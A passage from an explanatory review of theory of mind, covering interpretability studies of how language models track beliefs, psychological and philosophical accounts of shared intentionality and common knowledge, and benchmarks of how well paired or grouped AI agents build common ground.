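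To test the answer lookback, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The question is the same, but the answer is now the first drink. They copied the activity at the last token from the run on this story into the run on the original story. If the activity contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should find the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

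The model did both, depending on the layer. Copying the activity at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. So the activity carries the label first, and the word replaces it a few layers later. The table lists this and the other swaps in Llama-3-70B, which answers "coffee" without a swap.

| Activity swapped | New answer | Layers |
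|---|---|---|
| At the names and containers, with the drinks frozen | beer | 20–34 |
| At the drinks | beer | 33–38 |
| At the last token, label | beer | 34–52 |
| At the last token, word | tea | after 56 |

For the swap at the drink words, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activity at "beer" with the activity at "beer" from the other story, and did the same for "coffee". The words were identical, so only their labels could have changed the answer.

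The first row includes a control. Swapping the labels at the names and containers should normally change nothing, because the model copies the new labels to both the drinks and the last token, so the two copies still match. As expected, the swap reliably changed the answer only when the researchers froze the activity at the drinks. If the swap had simply damaged the model, freezing should not have made this difference.

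### When Bob can see Carla

Suppose the story also says that Bob can observe Carla but she cannot observe him. Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookup, the visibility lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and passes another to the tokens that follow. At those later tokens, it uses the label to retrieve information from the sentence.

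To test this, the experiment copied the model's activity from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, which should change the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Replacing the activity at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This makes sense if two copies of a label have to match.

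It is less clear what the model fetches. It may be Carla's order label, which would let the model treat what Carla did as something Bob knows, but a story with only two characters is not enough to tell. With three characters, all three models still succeeded when no character could see another, but none consistently solved the stories that said who could see whom. So the step that most resembles theory of mind, working out what someone knows from what they see, is the least understood and probably the least robust.

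Bob and Carla's story also contains no false belief. Bob is right about the bottle and, unless he can see Carla, knows nothing about the cup. Characters do hold false beliefs in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, and Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookups there. The answer lookback occurred at nearly the same layers. However, the model encoded the labels differently in BigToM, and the researchers could repeat only some of their experiments, so they call this evidence preliminary.

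### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The lookbacks are good evidence that these models do more than recall a stock answer. The models keep separate records of who put what where, and combine them to answer the question. If they had only memorised typical stories, we would not expect swapping in a label from another story to make them answer "beer".

But the same machinery may track any labelled fact, not only beliefs. Nothing in the binding or answer lookback requires Bob to have a mind, and the same labels would work in a story about a first shelf with a bottle and a second shelf with a cup. Even the visibility lookback could be a rule that copies Carla's entries into Bob's list, as a database does when one user gets access to another's files.

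Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested this objection, mainly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues had found lookbacks. They used three kinds of problem:

- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- Photograph: someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
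- Code: a Python program stores a list, makes a copy and changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each problem, something keeps an old value after the world has changed. In matched versions, its value is current because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads in turn. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, affected whether the model gave the old or the current value. A later group retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects in the first group of experiments was similar across problems, with a correlation of 0.76 between belief and photograph problems and 0.87 between belief and code problems.

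They then steered 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs, using directions from each kind of problem, and measured the shift in the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. On the belief stories, the direction from beliefs shifted this gap by 20.9, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1. The transfer was weaker the other way. On the code problems, the direction from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of code's own direction.

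The standard interpretation of brain-imaging studies is that human adults have a brain region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialised part in Qwen. They caution that one may still exist, because they used only three story templates and looked for what the tasks had in common.

One study, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), does seem to have found a specialised head. It used an AI research system to investigate Pythia-1B, a small model. The prompts said, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The final is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy about James's belief from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy about the real location was still 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy about the real location from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy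 about James's belief to 100%. But the prompt states James's belief, so the model only has to repeat it. The heads may separate what the prompt says from what the model learned in training, regardless of who holds the belief.

A model could have theory of mind even if it tracks beliefs with machinery it also uses for other things. People also need memory and attention to follow what Sally knows, and any system that tracks beliefs has to store them. A belief would differ from other labelled facts in its connection to what someone wants and does. Zhu and colleagues' work offers slight evidence of this connection. Pushing Mistral along the direction they found with questions about beliefs also raised its accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do, from 30% to 40%. But they pushed against the facts in every story, so the gain could come from correcting the same bias.

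### Nested beliefs in newer models

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked inside Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, two newer and larger models than Zhu and colleagues used, while they answered questions about beliefs within beliefs. An example would be "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles the answer, and the nesting adds no real difficulty. The paper therefore used stories in which each additional "thinks" depends on a different event.

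Many of the wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question that left out some of the people. For example, when a question involved all four people, the model might give the place where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's on questions with four people.

The researchers then stopped the models from drawing on particular paragraphs. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made that answer at least 160,000 times less likely, while hiding the paragraphs for shorter questions had much smaller effects. When the model had answered a shorter question, the paragraph that settled that question mattered most in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other, so these errors came from looking up the wrong event. The information about each person went straight from their name to the last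 token, without passing through the other names, which suggests that the models do not work through the beliefs one at a time.

These experiments covered only direct answers. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 20% on the four-person questions when answering directly and about 60% with reasoning switched on. A reasoning model can write down what Ben thinks before turning to Carol, so it may keep part of its record of beliefs in its own text, where lookups could work quite differently. You and colleagues did not examine the internal activity behind the answers given with reasoning.

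Another gap in this research is natural conversation. Half of You and colleagues' texts are dialogues, but the researchers designed them around the questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that models mostly failed to report what Alex used to believe, but they examined only the models' answers. Their conversations might suit patching well because each change of belief comes at a planned turn, typically between the fourth and the eighth. Patching could show whether the new belief overwrites the old one or the model keeps both and retrieves the wrong one.

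### Inside a player

In all of these experiments, the model reads about other people. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies models as players in repeated games where players choose simultaneously, a simple form of poker, and a word game called The Chameleon. The researchers trained probes to read what a model believed about hidden parts of the game, such as the opponent's strategy or cards, and then used the probes' weights as steering directions.

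In the repeated games, steering the model towards a different belief about its opponent moved the model's strategy closer to the intended one in about 70% of trials. The paper describes the influence of these beliefs on action as weak, since the strategy would presumably end up closer about half the time even if steering had no effect. This fits the earlier finding that models can predict an opponent's move and still fail to play the winning reply.

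It could also mean that the probes found the wrong direction. Mistral's answers barely changed when Zhu and colleagues pushed its activity towards "true for the character", but they changed a lot when the direction also accounted for the facts. A player might likewise rely on a belief about its opponent that it encodes in some other way.

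## What do psychologists mean by shared intentionality and collective mind?

In the tests described so far, one mind keeps track of another from the outside. A reader works out what Kailey missed, or a seeker guesses where a hider will go. But people also act together, as when two friends carry a sofa downstairs, and they use "we" to describe what they are doing. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what "we" adds to an understanding of individual minds.

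### Joint attention and joint goals

The psychologist Michael Tomasello once explained human culture mainly by people's ability to understand each other's intentions. Later experiments suggested that some other primates understand intentions better than he had thought, although they do not collaborate or pass on culture as humans do. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) therefore proposed that humans differ in having shared intentionality, the capacity to do things together as a "we". They argued that this requires both the ability to understand others and the motivation to share experiences with them.

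Two people with a joint goal want to achieve something together, not just to see it done. Tomasello and colleagues describe a child who wants a box to be open. If somebody opens it before she gets there, she is happy. But if her goal is to open it herself with her new scissors, she is unhappy if somebody else does it. Similarly, if two children want to build a tower together, neither gets what they want when an adult builds it for them.

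In Tomasello's later work, shared intentionality develops in two steps. From about nine months, infants attend to things jointly with an adult, and they soon begin to collaborate with one partner at a time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on shared intentionality, partners with a joint goal must each have the goal of acting together, and must know together that they both have it. Each also has their own role. From about three years, children also begin to think as members of a group, following its norms and objecting when others break them. *Human and nonhuman norms* points out that some theories of norms give the group a less central place.

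Tomasello contrasts children with great apes, which seem to show their understanding of others mostly when competing. Koreň, in *Joint Intentionality*, describes experiments in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food, some of which only the subordinate could see. The subordinate went for those pieces more often, as if it had worked out what its rival could see. But Kern and Moll (2017), in *On the transformative character of collective intentionality*, summarise Tomasello's comparisons of apes and children, which found that apes do not point things out to each other or attend jointly, and that they cooperate mainly to reach their own goals.

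Other researchers report that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, do attend jointly and make joint commitments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects that, if so, it is unclear why apes have not created artefacts and practices like those of humans. This objection is rather weak, because apes could lack these for other reasons, such as having no language.

### Three accounts of "we intend"

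Philosophers had already asked what it takes for two people to share an intention. Michael Bratman's answer uses only the intentions and knowledge of individuals. Suppose you and I paint a house together. On the version of his account that Koreň discusses, we share the intention to do so if:

1. I intend that we paint the house, and so do you.
2. Each of us intends that we do this because of both intentions, and through individual plans that fit together.
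3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

The second condition excludes a case in which I intend to paint the house red, you intend to paint it blue, and each of us hopes to finish first.

John Searle thought individual intentions never add up to a shared one. Kern and Moll illustrate his argument with a tennis doubles team that decides to play the Australian formation, where the two players stand almost in line from front to back. The server intends to serve past their partner's left shoulder, and the partner intends to cut off the return. Neither player can individually intend to play the formation. Searle concludes that "we intend" is a basic state of mind that cannot be reduced to "I intend" and "you intend".

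Margaret Gilbert's account starts from joint commitment. If I ask whether you want to go for a walk and you say "Sure", we have committed ourselves together, and each of us may rebuke the other for wandering off. Bratman's conditions include no such commitment. If you lose interest halfway through painting the house, his first condition is no longer met, but that alone does not explain why you owe me an apology.

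Bratman could answer Searle by saying that each tennis player intends that *we* play the formation. Critics object that "we" then appears inside each individual's intention, so the account has not explained it. Kern and Moll add that children take part in simple cooperation by their first birthday but cannot plan future actions until three or four years later, and such planning is central to Bratman's theory. This counts against it as a description of infants, though the theory could still be right about adults painting a house.

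In *Simulation and the We-mode*, Bianchin argues that individual minds produce "we" representations by simulating other people, as in the simulation theory of mind. He still holds that the resulting intentions cannot be reduced to individual ones. Whether "we" reduces to "you and I" may therefore depend on whether the question is about the process or the intentions it produces.

### I know that you know that I know

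Bratman's third condition, common knowledge, is harder to meet than it sounds. Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Worlds and Shared Minds*, describe a meeting during which you and a coworker smile at each other because you are about to have a picnic. You see through the window that it has started to pour, but your coworker keeps smiling. She may not have noticed the rain, or she may be consoling you. You can only take her smile as consolation if you think she knows that you know about the rain. And if she wants you to take it that way, she has to know that you know that she knows that you know.

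Steven Pinker's favourite example, in Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), is Phoebe's line "They don't know that we know they know we know" from the television series *Friends*.

If E(p) means that everyone in a group knows p, then p is common knowledge when every statement in this endless list is true:

E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), …

No finite part of the list is enough. In a well-known puzzle, two armies will win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone will lose. One general sends a messenger with the time of the attack. The enemy may catch the messenger, so the general will not attack until he hears that the message arrived. The other general knows this, and will not attack until she hears that her confirmation arrived, and so on. However many messages get through, the general who sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

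Nobody can hold an endless list in mind, but a short statement can have the same content. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give this one:

n: Ed and Sally know x, and Ed and Sally know n.

Because n refers to itself, it implies every level of knowledge without listing any. De Freitas and colleagues think people use a similar shortcut. When people witness an event openly and together, they sense that it is "out there", and can work out particular levels if they need them.

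People may also manage with less than common knowledge. *Beyond unison* describes common p-belief, in which everyone believes something with a probability of at least p, believes with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. If p is close to 1, people behave nearly as they would with common knowledge. It also helps to treat what you know as common knowledge by default. *How could we make a social robot?* suggests that people do this, and then set aside whatever is evidently private, such as the names of their relatives.

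### Butchers, bakers and a car crash

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether common knowledge affects what people do. Participants played the roles of butchers and bakers. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs and buns together, which earned more but only if their partner made the same choice. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller animals alone.

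Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) reports how often participants in a study by Kyle Thomas and colleagues tried to work together. About 15% tried when they knew that working together could benefit them but not whether their partner knew. About 50% tried when they also knew something about their partner's knowledge, and 85% tried when a loudspeaker announced the information to both.

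This does not show that anyone inferred what their partner knew. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals use the full moon to synchronize the release of their eggs and sperm without any idea of what other corals know. A loudspeaker might likewise prompt people to cooperate without their thinking about what others know.

They therefore asked 60 people what the characters in three stories were thinking. In one story, Edward and Sally are watering their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version of this story, Sally isn't there, and her roommate tells her that Edward saw the crash. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking, for example, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", which has two levels of nesting. The table gives the average ratings across the three stories when both characters had openly witnessed the event.

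| Edward's thought | Certainty |
|---|---|
| The event happened | 87.7 |
| Two levels of nesting | 76.2 |
| Four levels | 74.1 |
| Six levels | 72.5 |

If participants had worked through each level in turn, their certainty would probably have fallen more steeply between two levels and six. They also read a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and chose between commentators who disagreed about it. When the event was public, 63.3% sided with the commentator who thought that Edward and Sally had such knowledge at any number of levels, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew that the other knew. In a second study, participants watched animated films in which two security guards see a student spill coffee. The corresponding figures were 89.5% when the guards could see each other and 17.5% when they could not.

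These results support the idea of a shortcut, but people also used it when they shouldn't have. Even when the guards could not see each other, participants gave nested beliefs average ratings of 30 to 36. Two of the three researchers made the same kind of mistake while designing the study, crediting a character with one level of belief too many until the third noticed.

### What an infant has to understand

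If joint attention requires common knowledge, it is hard to see how a baby could manage it. Tomasello has written that an infant attends to the adult's attention to an object, to the adult's attention to the infant's own attention, and so on. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, finds this implausible because the little evidence available suggests that children attribute beliefs about beliefs only from about age six. Koreň has a similar objection to Tomasello's use of Bratman. As philosophers understand intention and knowledge, nobody can fully grasp either without grasping belief, and Tomasello himself thinks that children do not understand belief until about age four.

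Tomasello replies that infants do not go through this reasoning explicitly, and that the infant and the adult simply know together that they are attending to the same thing. Laing responds that this does not make clear what it would mean to reason in this way implicitly, or to know something "together".

Nested attention may not even be enough for joint attention. In one of Laing's examples, John, in a lecture theatre, notices a spaniel playing outside. Jane secretly watches him watching it. He notices and secretly watches her watching him. They could keep adding levels without attending to the dog jointly. But if they catch each other's eye and smile, they attend to it jointly at once.

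Koreň suggests starting from a simpler account by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill. Two people have a shared goal if each acts towards the same outcome, expects the other to do so, and expects the outcome to result from both their actions. They do not need common knowledge or any beliefs about each other's intentions, so a one-year-old could plausibly have such a goal. But chimpanzees hunting together might have one too, and Tomasello would then need another explanation for why children and apes differ.

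According to Laing, communication joins John's attention to Jane's. This account could also require too much of infants, because on one influential view of communication, an infant would have to recognise that the adult wants her to look at something, and wants her to do so partly because she recognises this wish. Laing's version requires only that people can capture and direct each other's attention. We tend to look at anyone who is looking at us, whatever we take their intentions to be. When two people make eye contact, each holds the other's attention. Laing compares this to a handshake, which is one action by two people. An adult can then look at a toy, which draws the infant's gaze to it, and a second exchange of looks makes the toy part of their common ground, the information that partners treat as shared between them.

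This seems to fit infants better than endless nesting does, and it explains why John and Jane's secret glances don't count as joint attention. But some philosophers, such as John Campbell, regard joint attention as a form of perception that doesn't consist of anything simpler. If Laing is right, people can see the same thing at the same moment without jointly attending to it.

### One mental state for the whole group

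In *Theory of collective mind*, Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues (2023) propose that people often avoid the regress by attributing one unified mental state to a group that includes themselves. If Sally thinks "we saw the crash", she does not have to ask whether Edward knows that she knows, because the thought does not separate his knowledge from hers. The attribution is Sally's, and it can be wrong, for instance if Edward was looking at his phone. Shteynberg and colleagues do not claim that the group itself has a mind.

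Ordinary theory of mind research focuses on people whose beliefs differ and avoids cases where they agree, such as when two friends both believe the TV remote is on the sofa. Shteynberg and colleagues are interested in these cases of agreement. This makes their theory hard to test, because a person who thinks "we know the remote is on the sofa" may behave just like one who thinks "the remote is on the sofa".

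The theory also explains why Sally stops asking about further levels better than it explains why she is justified in stopping. She still needs some sign that Edward saw the crash too, such as his standing next to her.

Shteynberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collective thought. In "we are aware of this tree", the group is the one who is aware, and the tree is what it is aware of. In "we are aware that we like this tree", the group is also aware of its own state of mind. They claim that the two have different effects:

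| | "We are aware of X" | "We are aware of how we feel about X" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | X gets more attention and has more effect | People are surer of what the group thinks or feels |
| Bonding | Slightly closer | Much closer |
| Cooperation | When it benefits the individual | Also when it may cost the individual |

The 2014 experiment with butchers and bakers is their main evidence for cooperation of the first kind. Both players heard a fact about their earnings over the loudspeaker, and each could gain from acting on it.

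### Experiencing things at the same time

According to Shteynberg and colleagues, people are especially likely to think as "we" when they receive the same information at the same time. If you watch a match live and I watch it the next day, I have to remember that you already know the score. In one study they cite, people who posted about a television show during its live broadcast used more words like "we" and "our", while those who posted afterwards used more words like "I" and "my".

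Other experiments compare people who experience something at the same time with people who experience it at different times. Those who experienced it at the same time remembered words better, enjoyed pleasant things more, felt sadder and more afraid in response to unpleasant ones, and were swayed more by persuasive messages. These effects were mostly clearest among people who were close to each other. But they are not entirely reliable, and one study using memory tests and brain recordings found no effect of shared attention on attention or memory.

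Watching something together also creates a slight bond. Children aged two and a half approached an unfamiliar adult sooner after watching a film with them. Chimpanzees and bonobos behaved similarly, so Shteynberg and colleagues suggest that great apes may have a basic form of collective representation. In another experiment, a partner made eye contact just as something appeared that both were watching. This brought children, but not apes, closer to the partner. The difference fits Tomasello's view that humans are especially motivated to share experiences, and supports Laing's emphasis on communicative looks. But the television viewers never looked at each other, so adults may be able to think as "we" without eye contact.

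Some of the evidence on the second kind of cooperation comes from an experiment with inkblots. Pairs of people had the same reaction to an inkblot, either at the same moment or ten seconds apart, and then played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The pairs who reacted ten seconds apart cooperated considerably less. Both groups reacted alike, so similarity alone cannot explain the difference. Shteynberg and colleagues infer that only the pairs who reacted simultaneously thought of themselves as sharing a state of mind. But reacting simultaneously may instead have made people like their partner more, and people may cooperate with those they like without thinking of a "we".

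A weakness of much of this research is that it measures the effects of synchrony and infers the collective thought behind them. Shteynberg and colleagues consider it an open question how best to measure such thoughts directly. *Shared experiences and prosocial responding* (October 2026) still describes the psychological processes behind the effects of shared experience as insufficiently understood.

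It is also unclear how far people merge with the group. Shteynberg and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a collective perspective depends on briefly suppressing the individual ones. However, *You, me, and us* found that walking in step with a virtual group increased people's sense of both overlapping with the others and controlling their own actions, and made the boundaries of their bodies feel clearer. The 2023 theory is compatible with this because it allows "we" and "I" to work side by side. After a film, for example, you might think "we all saw it", "each of us liked the story", and "only I liked the acting".

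### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

A collective perspective can also change how people choose. Team reasoning means choosing one's action by asking what "we" should do and then doing one's own part. The Hi-Lo game shows why some economists and psychologists think they need this idea. Two players choose High or Low without communicating, and earn the following:

| | You choose High | You choose Low |
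|---|---|---|
| I choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| I choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost anyone would choose High, but it is surprisingly difficult to say why an individual reasoner should. If I think that you will choose High with probability p, my average earnings are:

- for High: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- for Low: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

High is better if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. If I put p at 0.2, Low earns me 0.8 on average and High earns me 0.4.

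Your choice depends on p, how likely you think I am to choose High. The rules don't determine p, which depends on what you think I expect you to do. If we both expect Low, we will both choose Low, and neither of us could do better by switching alone. Even if we agree that High–High is the best outcome, we may still have no reason to expect it.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players choose the stable outcome that is better for everyone. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* objects that this principle describes what people do without explaining it. Saying that High stands out as the obvious choice does not explain it either, because that gives me a reason to choose High only if I expect you to choose it for the same reason.

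A team reasoner instead asks, "Which of the four possible outcomes is best for us?" That outcome is High–High, so the team reasoner chooses High as their part in it, without needing to estimate p. This method requires a single best outcome, so it would not determine a choice if Low–Low also paid 2 each.

Level-k reasoning, described earlier, can also lead people to choose High in Hi-Lo, so that choice does not prove that they reason as a team. If a level-0 player chooses at random, p is one half, so a level-1 player chooses High, and so does every player at a higher level. But this explanation depends on what we assume about level 0. If level-0 players chose Low often enough that p was below one third, players at every higher level would choose Low too.

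Team reasoners also can't be sure that the other player is reasoning as part of the team. This matters little in Hi-Lo, because High remains the better choice as long as the chance that the other player chooses it is above one third. The uncertainty matters much more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, but someone who cooperates alone gets the worst result. A team reasoner may well cooperate anyway, but a player who cares only about their own earnings does better by betraying, however likely the other player is to cooperate.

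## Can two agents keep track of what both of them know?

In the Hi-Lo game, partners can both choose High without talking, because that outcome is clearly best for them. In most joint work, partners have more to settle, such as what "the red piece" refers to or who will edit which file. They do this by building common ground, which *Frame of Reference* (2026) describes as the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that accumulate between people as they talk.

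### How people build and repair it

Common ground is easier to reach than common knowledge, which requires endless levels of knowing. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) summarises Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's account, in which partners need only enough mutual belief for their current purposes. A remark joins the common ground only once both partners have enough evidence that the listener understood and accepted it.

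*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives examples from a puzzle that two partners solve by sending messages. When one partner mentions a red piece and there are several, the other asks which one. The first repairs the description by adding that the piece has three stripes. The other says "Done" and asks what comes next, which shows that they now agree on the piece. According to the research that *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) draws on, people tend to make such repairs early and prefer to correct their own words before anyone else does.

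Language models seem to skip many of these steps. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and others that models take fewer of these steps than people do and tend to assume common ground instead of building it.

Two agents can also fail at a joint task for reasons unrelated to common ground, such as misreading a picture, forgetting an earlier message or planning badly. A single agent's score when it has all the information is a useful baseline, because a pair that does much worse must be losing something by working as a pair.

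### A tailor and a surgeon

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, Google, July 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Its Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task gives each copy a profession and the same four words in random order. The copies win if they choose the same word, so they need a Schelling point, an option that each expects the other to find the obvious one.

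In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The right word depends on who knows what:

- **Both know the other's profession.** "Fabric" suits the tailor and "scalpel" suits the surgeon, but neither has the better claim. "Stitches" is the only word that suits both, so each can expect the other to choose it.
- **Only the tailor knows.** The surgeon has no reason to think of "fabric", or to see "stitches" as something the two have in common. The obvious word for the surgeon is "scalpel". The tailor can work this out, so both should choose "scalpel".
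- **Neither knows.** "Scalpel" stands out to the surgeon, but a stranger may not see it that way, and the same goes for the tailor and "fabric". Both should choose "bicycle", an everyday word unrelated to either job.

The last answer is less compelling than the others. A player might notice that "stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", which also makes it stand out. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how many would choose "bicycle".

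Each of 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of ten scenarios, three conditions and three prompts. One prompt asked only for a word, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to think about what the other player knew. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in 1 game out of 16, or about 6%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when one or both players knew the other's profession, whichever prompt it was given. Most models chose it in fewer than half of the games when both knew, and in about 20% to 30% when only one did. When neither knew, most chose it in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt that told them to think about their partner, and almost never with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in this condition without that prompt.

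When only the tailor knew, most mistakes came from the tailor choosing "fabric" or "stitches". One tailor reasoned, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon", although the prompt had said that the surgeon did not know. The model treated its private knowledge as mutual knowledge. When neither player knew, the usual mistake was similar, with the tailor choosing "fabric" as if it were the obvious word for everyone.

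This is fairly direct evidence of a failure to model the partner, because the prompt is only a few lines long and requires little perception, memory or planning. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word, which is another example of the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind.

The evidence about leading models is limited, though. Twelve of the 14 models have at most 31 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model. It also generated the scenarios, so its choice of which word suits both professions helped define the right answers. Each model played ten games per combination of condition and prompt, so one game changes its score by 10 percentage points.

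### Half a maze each

When partners can talk, they have a chance to discover such mistakes. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The score measures how far along the route they got:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

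Each model also attempted the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About a third of the models did worse with the half-maps, so some have trouble just combining them. But for nearly all the models, performance fell more when two copies held one half-map each. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap.

An exchange between two copies of Grok-3 is a clear case of presuming common ground. The first copy gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the mismatch. The first copy also said a square was open when it could not see that square, so part of the trouble was careless reading of the map.

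A pair's performance depends heavily on the first message. OpenAI's o3 began by laying out a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the squares it could not see. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In one published exchange where it spoke second, o3 partly copied its partner's looser style.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over its role. That message alone improved the result substantially, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the map and so could not have passed on a solution. The weaker models could evidently do much of the task once another model had established the common ground for them.

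### Pictures, maps and symbols

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) built four puzzles that divide information or tools between two agents. They ran 100 conversations on each puzzle in the baseline condition and 50 more on each with added instructions, such as describing things precisely and never resubmitting a failed answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Puzzle | How the agents differ | Baseline | With instructions | People, related tasks |
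|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | One sees a row of four abstract shapes, the other has to reproduce it | 34 | 46 | 78–96 |
| Grid | One can place only X, the other only O | 73 | 80 | 80–90 |
| Scenes | Each sees a picture with two different objects missing | 80 | 88 | 70–85 |
| Map | One sees the obstacles, the other moves | 55 | 68 | 87 |
| All | | 60.5 | 70.5 | |

The figures for people come from earlier studies with different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how people would do. The agents were all GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Hernandez and Wilson did not set out to compare models. The overall improvement from the instructions is statistically reliable, but the improvement on any one puzzle could be due to chance.

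GPT-4o also checked the conversations for errors. Ignoring feedback was the error that best separated failed conversations from successful ones, occurring in 78.5% of failures and 21.5% of successes. In one conversation about the symbols, an agent learned that two of its four choices were wrong, tried another row, and then submitted the original row again. In another, a tool reported one remaining difference between the grids, and both agents decided the tool was mistaken.

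A person working alone could make either of these mistakes. Hernandez and Wilson had no condition in which one agent received all the information, so their results don't show how much the agents lost by having to work together. The intervention doesn't show this either, because most of the added instructions would also be good advice for someone playing alone.

Vision was a bigger obstacle in *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a test in which two agents see the same room from different positions and discuss it to answer a question. Pairs of people answered 95% of questions correctly under the same rules, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 72%.

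In the task closest to common ground, working out which objects both partners can see, Gemini 3 Pro was correct 92% of the time. It was correct only 46% of the time when giving the direction of an object that only its partner could see, where guessing would give 25%, and it barely beat chance at judging whether a floor plan matched the room. Letting other models reason at length did not help with directions or floor plans. Sikarwar and colleagues attribute this to weak geometric understanding, which fits these results better than a failure to model the partner. They also found that people's descriptions became more precise as they came to agree, while models kept exploring without settling on a shared picture.

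### Facts that nobody mentions

Partners may also fail to build common ground because neither tells the other what they need to know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and each member also has a private fact pointing towards the right one. According to a 2012 review that *Consilience* (2026) summarises, human groups spend more time on the facts they all share and often miss the right answer as a result.

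Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, where people are ready to help, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one more fact:

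1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Finding the answer requires combining facts. Facts 1 and 2 together mean the bridge will flood. Facts 3 and 4 suggest the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. Stronger individual reasoning did not reliably help, and some versions of GPT-5 did no better in groups than GPT-4.1-mini.

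The researchers then made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore remember the facts and reason from them, and had failed earlier only because they didn't share them.

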